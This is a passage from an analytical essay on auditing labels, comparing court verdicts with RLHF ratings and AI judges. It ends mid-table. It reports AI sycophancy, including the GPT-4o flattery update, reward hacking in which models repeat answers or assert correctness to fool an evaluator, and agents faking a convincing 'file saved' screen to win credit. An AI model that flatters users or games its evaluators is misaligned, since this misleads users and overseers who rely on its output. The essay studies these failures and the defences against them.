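| Value of the outcome (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate at which people regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only ratings at the end of the conversation would have found the two assistants equally good. Users were almost as satisfied with the second assistant right after the conversation, which should make the method attractive to companies. However, the participants weren't spending their own money and could ask only a few set questions about features and prices.

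Showing raters a simulated outcome works best when the real outcome would arrive soon and clearly follow from the advice. A buyer can check a television's resolution within minutes, but bad investment advice may look good for years. A simulation also can't give raters information that the simulating model lacks. Liang and colleagues rightly argue that the simulation's mistakes are less dangerous than a customer's, because the assistant's choice of words can't influence the simulation's mistakes, but mistakes unrelated to wording can still mislead. If the simulation always showed expensive products to be better, the assistant would learn to recommend them.

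### How small preferences grow during training

These experiments do not show when training will increase a bad habit and when it will reduce it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a mathematical answer for one habit, agreeing with a user's false belief.

Suppose that a user states a false belief, and that the untrained model agrees with it with probability p. In an idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of every possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of training. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) among answers that agree with the user, and m₀ the average among answers that correct the user. Then

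change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀).

Agreement rises if m₁ is greater than m₀, and falls if it is smaller. The size of the change also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If m₁ is three times m₀, a model that agreed 20 percent of the time will agree 43 percent of the time after training, but one that agreed 1 percent of the time will agree only 3 percent. Raters' bad preferences about a question therefore have fairly little effect on a model that already answers it reliably.

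With very light training, only average rewards matter, and agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Reward models learn these rewards from raters, and under the usual formula the gap between the two averages is the average log-odds that a rater prefers an agreeing answer to a correcting one. This differs from how often agreeing answers win.

In an invented example, the untrained model agrees with the user half the time, using one of four equally likely answers, and otherwise gives a single correction. Raters prefer each of three agreeing answers to the correction 70 percent of the time. The fourth is so rude that they prefer it only 1 percent of the time. Agreeing answers win 53 percent of these comparisons overall, but their average reward is lower than the correction's because the rude answer's reward is so low.

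| Strength of training (β) | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 49% |
| 1 | 64% |
| 3 | 91% |

Light training slightly reduces agreement because it mainly makes the model avoid the rude answer. Once stronger training has removed that answer, it mostly favors the three polite answers that raters like. A developer who tested the model early in training could conclude that the ratings were making it more honest.

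Shapira and colleagues checked how often publicly available reward models favor agreement with a user's mistake. They added a mistaken opinion from the user, such as a tentative guess at the answer, to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for about 30 to 40 percent of questions.

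For those questions, generating more candidate answers and choosing the highest-scoring one made agreement more common, while for the rest it made agreement rarer. Ratings therefore favored the truth on most questions, and the same training can make a model better on some questions and worse on others. The exact percentage may not apply to ordinary use, because the researchers instructed the model to agree or to correct, and its answers may differ without those instructions.

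They also derive a remedy: subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. A penalty of log(m₁/m₀)/β, which is 0.56 in the example with β = 1, returns agreement to its level before training. The researchers did not test this, and it requires knowing which of the user's beliefs are false. A developer who knows that can already check answers to those questions independently, but still needs a way to protect the model on the others.

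Paid raters and users may also differ in how strongly they favor agreement. The researchers suggest that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because they are more likely to share the mistake. The researchers did not test this either, but it would help explain why the clearest commercial example involves ratings from users.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

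On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, among other changes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

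Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released the update because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the numbers look good.

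The user trial could not have revealed the problem, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. A developer who tests a verdict model on held-out verdicts makes the same mistake. The expert testers' opinions were vaguer than the numbers, but they didn't depend on whether users felt pleased.

OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up data, so its explanation is plausible but unproven. Whether the users were wrong is also debatable. If the buttons are supposed to record what people enjoy, the ratings may have been accurate. They became misleading when OpenAI treated enjoyment as a sign that the model was giving good advice.

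*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with a chatbot, suggests that the incentive persists. Some of the conversations could undermine users' own judgment and control. Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. This held for every type of risk in the study. Nobody had trained a model on these ratings, but training on them would reward the conversations that most needed correction.

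### Corrections are more useful than approval

Developers should still pay attention to what users write. A thumbs-up records only that someone liked an answer, but a user who writes "that command deletes every account" is supplying a fact. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how much such corrections help.

In one experiment, researchers took good answers to 500 difficult questions and had a language model insert errors, for example by removing the condition that limited a database command to inactive accounts. They then asked two models to improve the damaged answers, with or without simulated user feedback. The larger model fixed 96 percent of the errors with feedback and 86 percent without it. The smaller one fixed 78 percent with feedback and 43 percent without it.

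The researchers also used another language model as a judge to compare the improved answers. They looked at cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the error. The judge chose that answer 81 percent of the time when the smaller model had written both, but only 55 percent of the time when the larger one had. In the remaining cases, it chose the answer that still contained the error or rated the two equal.

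Many developers now use language models as raters. This removes some human weaknesses, but a model that can't find an error when writing an answer often can't find it when judging one. On real conversations, the model judge did even worse, choosing correctly in 34 to 54 percent of cases. Those figures are less reliable because the automated check for whether an answer had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with human reviewers.

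### How far the comparison with courts holds

Courts and raters have the same basic weakness, because the source of a claim also shapes how it is presented. A prosecutor seeking a conviction prepares the witnesses, and a language model trained to get high ratings writes the answer being rated. The person who decides sees the evidence and the presentation together and may not be able to separate them.

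A model has more freedom than a prosecutor, however. A prosecutor with a weak case can coach a witness or drop the charge, but can't easily switch to a crime that is simpler to prove, whereas a model can give whichever answer is easiest to defend. There is also usually no one arguing against the model's answer, as a defense lawyer would in court. Both differences make the problem worse for ratings.

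The number of decisions also matters, because a large set of ratings averages out careless mistakes but makes small biases detectable. Suppose raters choose the more confident of two otherwise equal answers 52 percent of the time. In 100 comparisons, chance typically shifts the result by about five percentage points, so a prosecutor with 100 trials would be unlikely to notice such a small preference. In 10,000 comparisons, chance shifts it by only about half a point, so a reward model can easily learn the preference and training can then exploit it.

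A lawyer learns slowly from a few trials, each with a different jury. Training can repeat the process far more often, because during RLHF a model produces many answers for the same reward model and adjusts to its scores. Judges can quickly become less reliable in this situation. In the first table in this section, false-acceptance rates rose by 18 to 24 points because the answers had changed, even though the readers and students had the same skills throughout.

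Courts also start from a presumption, so a jury that finds both sides unconvincing must acquit. A rater comparing two answers has no such default and usually has to choose one, even if both are wrong. If half of a model's answers are false, a quarter of randomly chosen pairs contain two false answers, and the rater still picks a winner from each of those pairs. That choice may show which answer is less wrong, or only which one sounds better.

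Adding a "neither" button would help, and a developer can do that much more easily than a country can change its standard of proof. But stricter raters may also reject more true answers, as more suspicious people did in the lie-detection studies. A model trained on ratings from very suspicious people might learn to avoid saying anything definite.

Jurors are also supposed to have no stake in the case, and a court would remove one who was related to the defendant. A thumbs-up, however, often comes from a user the model has just praised. Independent raters avoid this conflict, but they usually know less about what the user needed.

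Other differences make ratings easier to correct than verdicts. A developer can run a program against 34 tests in seconds or compare a sales claim with the product's specifications. Virginia could retest evidence from old convictions only because one analyst had kept samples. Developers can also show the same answer to another group of raters, or rewrite it in a plainer style and see whether raters still accept it, while a court can't repeat a trial with a less confident witness.

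Mistakes are also quicker to undo. Michael McKelvey's conviction stood for almost seven years after the laboratory found no cocaine. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o about a day after deciding to, although users may already have acted on the model's advice.

These advantages are greatest when someone can easily check the answer, as with programs and product features. Advice about a marriage or a career can't be checked against a list of correct answers, and an expert may need days to check a long research report. In such cases, raters have to rely more on their impressions, and developers are less likely to find out when those impressions are wrong.

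## Audits that check labels against independently established facts

To learn how many verdict labels are wrong, an auditor has to find out what happened without relying on the adjudicator. The auditor can recheck a random sample of past labels, plant cases whose answers are already known, or wait for the facts to emerge.

### Rechecking a random sample

The auditor lists every label of interest, draws some at random, looks for independent evidence about each one and counts the errors. If a share p of n checked labels is wrong, the usual 95 percent margin of error is roughly

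margin = 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n).

If 4 percent of the labels are wrong, estimating that share to within one percentage point takes about 1,475 checks. Halving the margin would take four times as many. The size of the dataset hardly matters, so 1,475 checks work about as well for 10 million labels as for 100,000. At an hour each, the 1,475 checks would take one person about 37 working weeks.

An audit that finds no errors is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds. If 1 percent of labels were wrong, a random sample of 300 would still contain no errors about 5 percent of the time. So an auditor who finds no errors in 300 checks can't rule out an error rate near 1 percent, which would mean about 10,000 wrong labels in a million.

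An overall error share also doesn't show whether the errors depend on presentation. In the earlier example of a thousand defendants, 9.5 percent of convictions with a confident witness were wrong, compared with 4 percent of those with a hesitant one. An auditor would need to check about 320 convictions of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. The auditor would also first have to suspect that the witness's manner mattered.

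Rechecking only accepted claims cannot find true claims that the adjudicator rejected. The court in that example convicted 50 innocent people and acquitted 180 guilty ones, so someone who rechecked every conviction would find the 50 wrongful convictions but none of the wrongful acquittals. They also couldn't calculate the false-acceptance rate of 25 percent without knowing how many innocent people the court acquitted. The retesting in Virginia and Harris County has this limit, since both programs started from convictions. Developers can avoid it fairly easily by keeping the answers that raters rejected.

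Missing evidence can make an audit's error estimate more uncertain than a small sample does. Suppose an auditor draws 1,475 labels but can't establish the facts for 148 of them, and finds 53 errors among the rest. The error share is 3.6 percent if all the unresolved labels are right and 13.6 percent if they are all wrong. Drawing more cases wouldn't narrow that range, so extra money would be better spent on resolving the difficult ones.

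### Combining a few checks with many predictions

Checks are expensive, but a model can cheaply guess which labels are wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to use such guesses without trusting them. The auditor averages the guesses over the unchecked labels, then uses the checked labels to measure and remove the model's bias. In the version given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026),

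estimate = λ × (average guess on unchecked labels) + average of (truth − λ × guess) on checked labels,

where λ sets how much weight the guesses get. At λ = 0, the estimate uses the checked labels alone.

In an invented example, 4 percent of 100,000 accepted claims are false. A model flags 80 percent of the false claims and 2 percent of the true ones, or 5.1 percent of the total. An auditor checks 1,000 claims chosen at random and happens to find 47 false ones. The model flagged 62 of those 1,000.

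| Method | Estimated error share | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's flags alone | 5.1% | 0.1 points |
| 1,000 checks alone | 4.7% | 1.2 points |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 5.1 + (4.7 − 6.2) = 3.6% | 1.0 points |
| Combined, λ = 0.61 | 4.0% | 0.9 points |

The flags alone give a very precise but wrong estimate, but they can help correct for a skewed sample. The model flagged 6.2 percent of the checked claims and only 5.1 percent of the others, which suggests that the auditor happened to draw too many doubtful cases. The combined estimate adjusts for this. Its margin of error is smallest at λ = 0.61, and matching that margin with checks alone would take about 1,900 checks.

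The presentation that misled the adjudicator may also mislead the model, causing it to miss the most persuasive false claims, but the checked sample will show how often this happens. The method makes no assumption about where the guesses come from, so poor guesses make the estimate less precise, sometimes much less, but do not bias it. If the model flagged 30 percent of claims at random, using λ = 1 would widen the margin from 1.2 points to 3.1. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing λ from the data, so that useless guesses get almost no weight.

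*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives two conditions for the method. The checked and unchecked cases must come from the same population, and the model must be independent of the data used for the estimate. An auditor therefore shouldn't train the model on the checked cases and then measure its bias on those same cases.

Drawing the audit sample from complaints breaks the first condition. Suppose that people complain about half of the false claims in the example and 5 percent of the true ones. If the auditor checks 1,000 of the claims that drew complaints, about 29.4 percent will be false, and the model will have flagged 24.9 percent. The combined estimate is then 5.1 + (29.4 − 24.9) = 9.6 percent, more than twice the real figure. The estimate can also be too low, because some people with good grounds for complaint never make one.

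Forensic laboratories face the same problem when they test only part of the evidence. The Houston Forensic Science Center's *HFSC Quality Manual* (2025) allows staff to draw conclusions about a whole population only if they use a statistical sampling plan with a stated confidence level.

### Fake evidence in a real laboratory

An auditor can plant a case disguised as ordinary work and record the adjudicator's decision. The auditor already knows the right answer, so no one has to reconstruct past events. Planting false claims measures the false-acceptance rate, but not the share of real labels that are wrong, because the auditor chose the mix of cases.

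Tests should be disguised because people may take more care when they know they are being tested. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that in a 1977 comparison of laboratories, false positives and false negatives were both more common on disguised samples than on declared tests. The paper also describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center began planting disguised test cases in 2015.

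Staff in a separate quality division invent a suspect, obtain a real police case number and prepare the evidence. They may use drugs the police were about to destroy, or blood with a known alcohol concentration. Police officers let the division submit requests in their names. By 2018, the target was for planted cases to equal 5 percent of each section's completed work.

Analysts had completed 901 planted cases by the end of 2018, and the laboratory rated every result satisfactory. They recognized 51 of the cases as tests, some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer. One firearms examiner correctly identified a test because a gun smelled familiar, although she had never examined it. The laboratory gives analysts a Starbucks gift card for a correct guess and charges them a dollar for a wrong one, then uses their reasons to make planted cases harder to recognize.

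The last column excludes the recognized cases and shows the highest error rate that is consistent, at the 95 percent level, with finding no errors.

| Type of evidence | Completed | Recognized as tests | Error rate could still be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood and urine | 381 | 13 | 0.8% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 1.2% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 2.8% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 13% |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 0 | 17% |

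The results for blood, urine and drugs are impressive, but we can learn very little from those for firearms and DNA. The program has continued, and Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026) shows 156 planted toxicology cases and 72 planted drug cases for 2025. Even if there were no errors in the 72 drug cases, the true error rate could still be 4 percent.

The average can also be good when one person's work is poor. KPRC 2's *Nearly 400 cases in Houston flagged due to forensic failures* (2024) reported that prosecutors had issued 392 notices of possible problems connected with a single analyst, whom the laboratory had dismissed. Planted cases would help detect such problems only if that analyst received enough of them in the kind of work that went wrong.

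Blood tubes were the main supply cost. The laboratory spent about $16,000 on the first 400 tubes. In 2018, it spent nearly $29,000 on toxicology supplies, while most other sections spent a few hundred dollars or nothing. Hundl and colleagues think a program needs at least two full-time staff.

An audit needs planted cases that can reveal both false positives and false negatives. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* describes 317 cases, of which 89 contained no alcohol and 228 contained it at one of five concentrations. If every planted sample contained alcohol, a laboratory could get a perfect score by reporting alcohol every time.

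### What counts as a correct answer

The answer key can also be wrong. In one Houston case, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the quality staff had contaminated the sample while preparing it. Auditors should check the key when an answer is unexpected, but if they always blamed the key, they would never find an error in the answers.

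Work graded "satisfactory" can also include many inconclusive answers. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) report in *Blind testing in firearms* on 51 planted cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases to see whether the same gun had fired them. The examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun, but they answered "inconclusive" for 31 percent of the true matches and 74 percent of the true non-matches.

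The laboratory does not count an inconclusive answer as an error, and for a damaged bullet it may be the only honest answer. Some test items were deliberately difficult, so these percentages probably don't describe ordinary casework. But a defendant whose gun did not fire the bullet needs an examiner to rule that gun out, and the examiners usually didn't. Anyone who uses such findings as training data should keep "inconclusive" as a separate label, because dropping those cases would make the examiners look perfect.

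Neuman and colleagues also excluded 12 comparisons because nobody could establish the right answer. Staff normally mark test bullets with an invisible ultraviolet pen, but either they had not marked these bullets or the marks had rubbed off.

*Solving Daubert’s Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that we can't judge how much forensic evidence is worth without knowing how often the process gives the wrong answer. The same reasoning applies to a rater's approval, which we can't evaluate without knowing how often the rater is wrong.

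### A thousand bad answers for an automated judge

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, gave deliberately bad answers to a language model that judges other models' answers to questions about images. The judge uses a rubric, or list of criteria, for each question. For criteria with a definite answer, such as a time or a number, the judge only extracts the value from the response, and ordinary software compares it with the correct value. The judge isn't shown the correct value, because it might copy that value instead of reading the response.

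The researchers built 1,000 bad answers, 250 of each of four types, and measured how often the judge wrongly gave credit. They also tested a version without the software comparison and another in which the judge could see the correct values.

| Type of answer | Usual judge | Without software comparison | Correct values visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers: accuracy | 95.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
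| No final answer: wrongly credited | 11.5% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Irrelevant: wrongly credited | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible: wrongly credited | 5.6% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Designed to fool the judge: wrongly credited | 18.0% | 21.2% | 22.4% |

A developer who compared the judges only on ordinary answers would have chosen the one without the software comparison, but that judge was easier to fool in every way the researchers tried. The differences are modest and some may be due to chance, but training could magnify them.

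In the test on ordinary answers, the "correct" scores came from combining the judgments of several leading models, so the 95 percent figure measures agreement with other judges. The planted answers are a better check because the researchers made them bad on purpose, but they contain only the tricks that the researchers and their attacking model came up with, and training may produce others.

### Waiting for the facts

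Some labels can be checked against later events without a special investigation, such as when a patient recovers, a borrower repays a loan, or a laboratory tests a suspected drug. To use such events, an auditor saves each decision and the information behind it, and specifies in advance which event will count and how long to wait for it. This prevents anyone from choosing the follow-up period that makes the labels look most accurate. The auditor then compares each decision with the later event.

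Checking labels against facts that emerge later costs little per case, but the wait can be long and many facts never emerge. If 4 percent of labels are wrong and a tenth of the undiscovered errors come to light each year, an audit will find errors in only 1.1 percent of labels after three years and 2.6 percent after ten. Recent labels will therefore look more reliable than old ones, even if the adjudicator hasn't improved.

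The decision can also prevent the event that would show whether it was correct. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, no one can see whether the defendant would have been dangerous if released. A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject and see whether they repay, but a court can't release defendants at random to find out who is dangerous.

A chatbot's model may have changed several times before the result of its advice is known. The simulated purchases that Liang and colleagues showed to raters avoid this delay, but they replace the real outcome with a forecast.

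### A few known answers during training

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) put known answers into the training itself, whereas audits normally measure a problem after it has happened. They trained a small language model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it according to how likely an evaluator was to answer "yes" to "Is the answer correct?" The evaluator was the same model and had no answer key.

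At first, accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent, almost matching a version trained with the true answers. When the researchers continued training for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to repeat its final answer many times or assert that "the only logical conclusion" was that the answer was correct, and the evaluator accepted these answers.

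Replacing the single evaluator with a panel of four models made the reward steadier, but accuracy still collapsed. The model found empty arguments that most of the panel accepted. As with Cournot's judges, agreement among the evaluators did not protect against a weakness they shared.

The researchers then showed the evaluator the true answers to some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator saw 10 percent of the answers and declined only slightly when it saw 1 percent.

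The form of the reward may help explain why so few problems with an answer key were enough. The reward was the logarithm of the evaluator's probability of saying "yes", which falls steeply as that probability approaches zero. Suppose that without a key, the evaluator gives an empty argument 99 percent and a real solution 90 percent, while with a key it gives the empty argument 0.001 percent and the real solution 99 percent. Submitting the empty argument instead of the real solution then gains ln(0.99 / 0.90), or about 0.095, when there is no key and loses about 11.5 when there is one. If 1 percent of problems have a key, the average gain from cheating is 0.094 and the average loss is 0.115, so cheating lowers the total reward. If the reward were the probability itself, the gain would be 0.089 and the loss only 0.010, so a model trained on it would be rewarded for cheating.

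These probabilities are invented, and Rentschler and Roberts offer a simpler explanation, that the known answers anchor the evaluator's idea of correctness. Either way, developers can't rely on the 1 percent figure elsewhere.

The task is also easier in mathematics than in most subjects. The model could not distinguish problems with an answer key from those without one, so training on the keyed problems encouraged it to solve all of them. If a developer had answer keys only for arithmetic and used the same training for medical advice, the model could learn to do arithmetic accurately but give medical advice that is merely persuasive. Known answers need to cover the kinds of question that the judge evaluates poorly, but answers to those questions are often the hardest to get.

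### Correcting rewards for the judge's mistakes

A developer can also measure how often the judge is wrong and adjust its scores. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) does this for agents that carry out tasks by clicking and typing. A judge model looks at the final screenshot and gives a score of 1 if it decides the agent completed the task and 0 if not.

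The researchers set aside a third of their own tasks, established whether the agent had really succeeded at each, and calculated the judge's error rates for each operating system. They then replaced every score with

corrected reward = (judge's score − b) / (a − b),

where a is the share of successful attempts that the judge accepts and b is the share of failed attempts that it accepts. This is the same correction for uniform error that follows from the acceptance formula.

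On Linux, the judge accepted only about 48 percent of successful attempts and about 25 percent of failed ones. An accepted attempt therefore gets a reward of about 3.3, and a rejected one gets −1.1. With these rewards, successful attempts average 1 and failed attempts average 0, as they should.

The researchers trained a separate agent for each operating system and tested it on public sets of tasks.

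| Share of tasks completed | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Trained on the judge's raw scores | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Trained on corrected scores | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Corrected scores gave better results than raw scores on all three, by an average of 5.1 points, but the reason is less clear. Within a single operating system, the correction shifts and scales every score by the same amounts, so it doesn't change which attempts score higher. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that this kind of change makes no difference to their training method on average, although the scale of the rewards can affect how well training works in practice. The gains may therefore come mostly from better-scaled rewards rather than from removing the effect of the judge's mistakes.

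When the judge's errors depend on how a result is presented, the same correction can fail to remove a bad incentive. Suppose the judge accepts 80 percent of successes, 10 percent of ordinary failures and 60 percent of failures that end on a convincing screen, such as a fake "file saved" message. If a tenth of the failures in the test set end on such a screen, the measured value of b is 15 percent. An agent that succeeds half the time when it tries honestly could instead fake the result every time.

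| Agent's strategy | Average raw score | Average corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Try honestly, succeed half the time | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Fake a convincing result every time | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Faking does better under both scores. As training makes faking more common, a growing share of failures are convincing, so the measured value of b also becomes out of date. Sumyk and Kosovan recognize that error rates may vary by task and change as the agent improves, and suggest estimating them separately for different kinds of task.

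That would fix this example if the developer knew to separate the convincing screens. With a = 80 percent and b = 60 percent for those screens, a faked result would earn 0 on average. But a test set with 400 failures would contain only 40 convincing ones, so the estimate of b would have a margin of error of about 15 points. The correction divides by a − b, which is only 20 points, so an error that large could make faking look much better or worse than it is. The developer would need to deliberately collect more convincing failures and remeasure the rates as training continues.

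### When the people under review made the record

All of these methods require an independent check, though independence is often a matter of degree. A useful test is whether the evidence could have contradicted the adjudicator if the adjudicator was wrong.

Whether a check is independent depends on the question it is used to answer. A laboratory test independently establishes what a powder is, but if the police planted real drugs, a correct result would support a false charge. Even Virginia's DNA tests relied on Mary Jane Burton having filed her swabs correctly.

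Houston's planted cases have a milder form of this problem. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes the laboratory as operating independently within the justice system, and its quality division is separate from the sections it tests. But the firearms section's own managers created the evidence, decided what result to expect and judged whether an inconclusive answer was acceptable. They had the expertise, but also a reason to want their section to do well. An outside examiner could have reviewed the inconclusive answers without knowing who gave them.

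An AI agent often produces the record used to judge its work. A screenshot shows what the agent left on the screen, and a written summary contains what it chose to report. If the task was to save a file, the developer can use separate software to open the file and compare its contents with the request. The agent should not be able to edit that software or its results. The developer should also save the files before the judge sees anything, so that someone can still check them if the judge turns out to be easy to fool.

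## Audits that change the judge or the presentation and hold the facts fixed

An auditor can change something that should make no difference, such as which judge hears the case or how confidently a witness speaks, and see whether the label or the model's score changes too. This is possible even when no test, answer key or later event can settle what is true. Nobody can observe how a child would have fared with the other parent, for example, and an asylum court rarely learns what an applicant would have faced at home.

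### Predicting the label from the judge alone

The easiest audit of this kind uses only existing records. The auditor trains a model to predict the label from the judge's name and other details with no bearing on the facts, such as the courtroom or the day of the week, excluding all the evidence. If the judges hear similar cases, any improvement over guessing from the overall acceptance rate measures how much the label depends on the judge rather than the facts.

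Accuracy can fail to show this improvement. Suppose two judges hear equal numbers of similar claims, and one accepts 10 percent while the other accepts 40 percent. "Rejected" is the best guess for both, so knowing the judge leaves accuracy at 75 percent. But knowing the judge reduces squared error by 12 percent, and a model that uses this information ranks a random accepted claim above a random rejected one 70 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The asylum models that used only the judge's name similarly had a small gain in accuracy and a large gain in ranking.

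The auditor should compare judges within one court and one period, because a judge's name can also reveal where and when a case was heard. The date needs similar care, because both the political climate and conditions in applicants' home countries change over time. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) concludes that the political climate and the individual judge are the main outside influences on asylum decisions.

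Developers can run the same test on human-labeled data by adding each worker's ID to the model's inputs. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) did this for several language datasets, and the ID improved predictions on all of them. The workers had written the examples themselves, so the ID may have conveyed their writing habits as well as their judgment.

Labels can depend on more than the facts even when the gain is zero. In the example of a thousand defendants, if a confident witness sways every judge equally, adding the judge's name doesn't improve the predictions. Adding the witness's manner would, but the auditor would have to think to record it.

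### When cases reach judges at random

Random assignment removes most of the doubt about whether judges hear similar cases. Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, describe a 1932 study of New Jersey judges who received defendants at random. The most severe judge imprisoned 57.7 percent of those convicted and the most lenient 33.6 percent. The same study reported that more than a hundred mathematics teachers gave one exam paper scores ranging from 28 to 92.

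Comparing only the harshest and most lenient judges exaggerates the differences, because luck makes some judges look harsher or more lenient than they are. If 23 judges each had a true grant rate of 50 percent and decided 50 cases, the highest and lowest observed rates would typically be about 27 points apart. But luck can't explain all of the variation in a well-known study of Los Angeles asylum judges, in which 23 judges who had each heard at least 50 Chinese applicants granted between 9 and 81 percent of the claims.

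Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, argue that researchers have drawn the wrong conclusion from such gaps. Grant rates alone don't show how often two judges would disagree about the same case. If their rates are g₁ and g₂, then

|g₁ + g₂ − 1| ≤ share of cases on which they agree ≤ 1 − |g₁ − g₂|.

Two judges who each grant half their cases could agree on all of them or on none.

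Auerbach and Sobel also think that earlier studies compared judges who had not received similar cases. Some judges had served in different years, and others had taken over cases that a colleague started. For 92,218 applications filed between 2007 and 2014 in the 16 busiest courts, they compared the first judge assigned with another who was in court on the same day. They estimated that the two would agree on between 62.7 and 88.4 percent of cases, with a preferred figure of 78.2 percent. They conclude that the broad condemnation of these judges as partial is largely unsubstantiated.

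The preferred figure assumes that evidence missing from the database, such as the applicant's testimony, moves different judges in the same direction. That is doubtful for presentation, since one judge may take nervousness as a sign of lying and another as a sign of trauma. Judges granted 30 percent of the applications and denied only 10 percent, while the rest were withdrawn, abandoned or closed in some other way. The study also counts these other closures together with denials as "not granted", so two judges can agree without either rejecting the claim.

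Even so, disagreement sets a minimum average error rate, as the gap between the two New York asylum judges did. If two judges agree on 78.2 percent of cases, their average error rate is at least half of the remaining 21.8 percent, or 10.9 percent. At the highest agreement rate the data allow, the minimum is 5.8 percent.

This reasoning assumes that each case has one right answer, which is clearer for facts than for judgments about risk. In a simple model that Chyn and colleagues use for bail, a judge detains a defendant whose chance of misconduct is at least

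threshold = b / (a + b + c),

where a is the cost of releasing someone who then misbehaves, b is the cost of detaining someone who would not have, and c is the benefit of detaining someone who would have. If c is zero and a judge considers both mistakes equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. A judge who considers a needless detention three times as bad has a threshold of 75 percent. They would treat a defendant with a 60 percent risk differently even if both had estimated the risk perfectly.

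### Using lenient judges to recover missing outcomes

Chyn and colleagues count at least 136 studies that use differences between decision-makers to estimate the effects of their decisions. The method can also supply some of the outcomes missing from selective labels, because a lenient judge releases people whom a strict judge would have detained.

Suppose a strict judge releases 60 percent of defendants, and 12 percent of all the judge's defendants later miss court. A lenient judge releases 80 percent, and 18 percent of all that judge's defendants miss court. The extra 20 percent released account for the extra 6 percent who miss court, so about 30 percent of the extra defendants released miss court. An auditor can compare that figure with the risk a model predicts for similar defendants.

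Besides random assignment, the calculation requires exclusion, meaning that the judges affect attendance only through the decision to release. If the lenient judge also ordered text-message reminders, the comparison would mix the effect of release with the effect of the reminders. The calculation also requires monotonicity, meaning that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would release.

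Monotonicity can easily fail when judges care about different things. Suppose 10 percent of defendants would be free only under the strict judge and 30 percent only under the lenient one, and that 15 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second would miss court. Both judges' figures would be the same as before, but the estimate of 30 percent would be too high for either group. The Houston bail magistrates may well differ in this way. Manchanda and colleagues found that a family assault charge was among the 15 most important features for only nine of the 21 magistrates.

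Auditors can partly test these conditions. They can check whether the judges' defendants have similar ages, charges and records, although this can't reveal differences that nobody recorded. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) describes an asylum study in which minors and LGBTQ applicants were disproportionately assigned to judges who rarely granted asylum, so simply comparing those judges with more generous ones would have been misleading. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) offers a test that uses all the relevant information in the data to detect violations, and a fallback that needs weaker assumptions. *Leniency Designs* (2025) gives a practical checklist covering similarity of cases and a weaker form of monotonicity.

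### Training on one judge and testing on another

Another audit is to train a model on one judge's decisions and test it on another's. The model should still perform well if it has mostly learned how facts lead to rulings, but worse if it has learned the first judge's habits.

Zambrano tried this with 18,937 French appeal court rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. The law lists factors to consider but doesn't rank them, which leaves judges a lot of discretion. Zambrano trained separate models for 13 judges with at least 300 rulings each, and one pooled model on the other judges' rulings. The inputs were facts available before the ruling, such as what each parent had asked for.

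The table shows average results for one of the three types of model, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The scores are again macro-F1.

| Model tested on a judge's cases | Average score |
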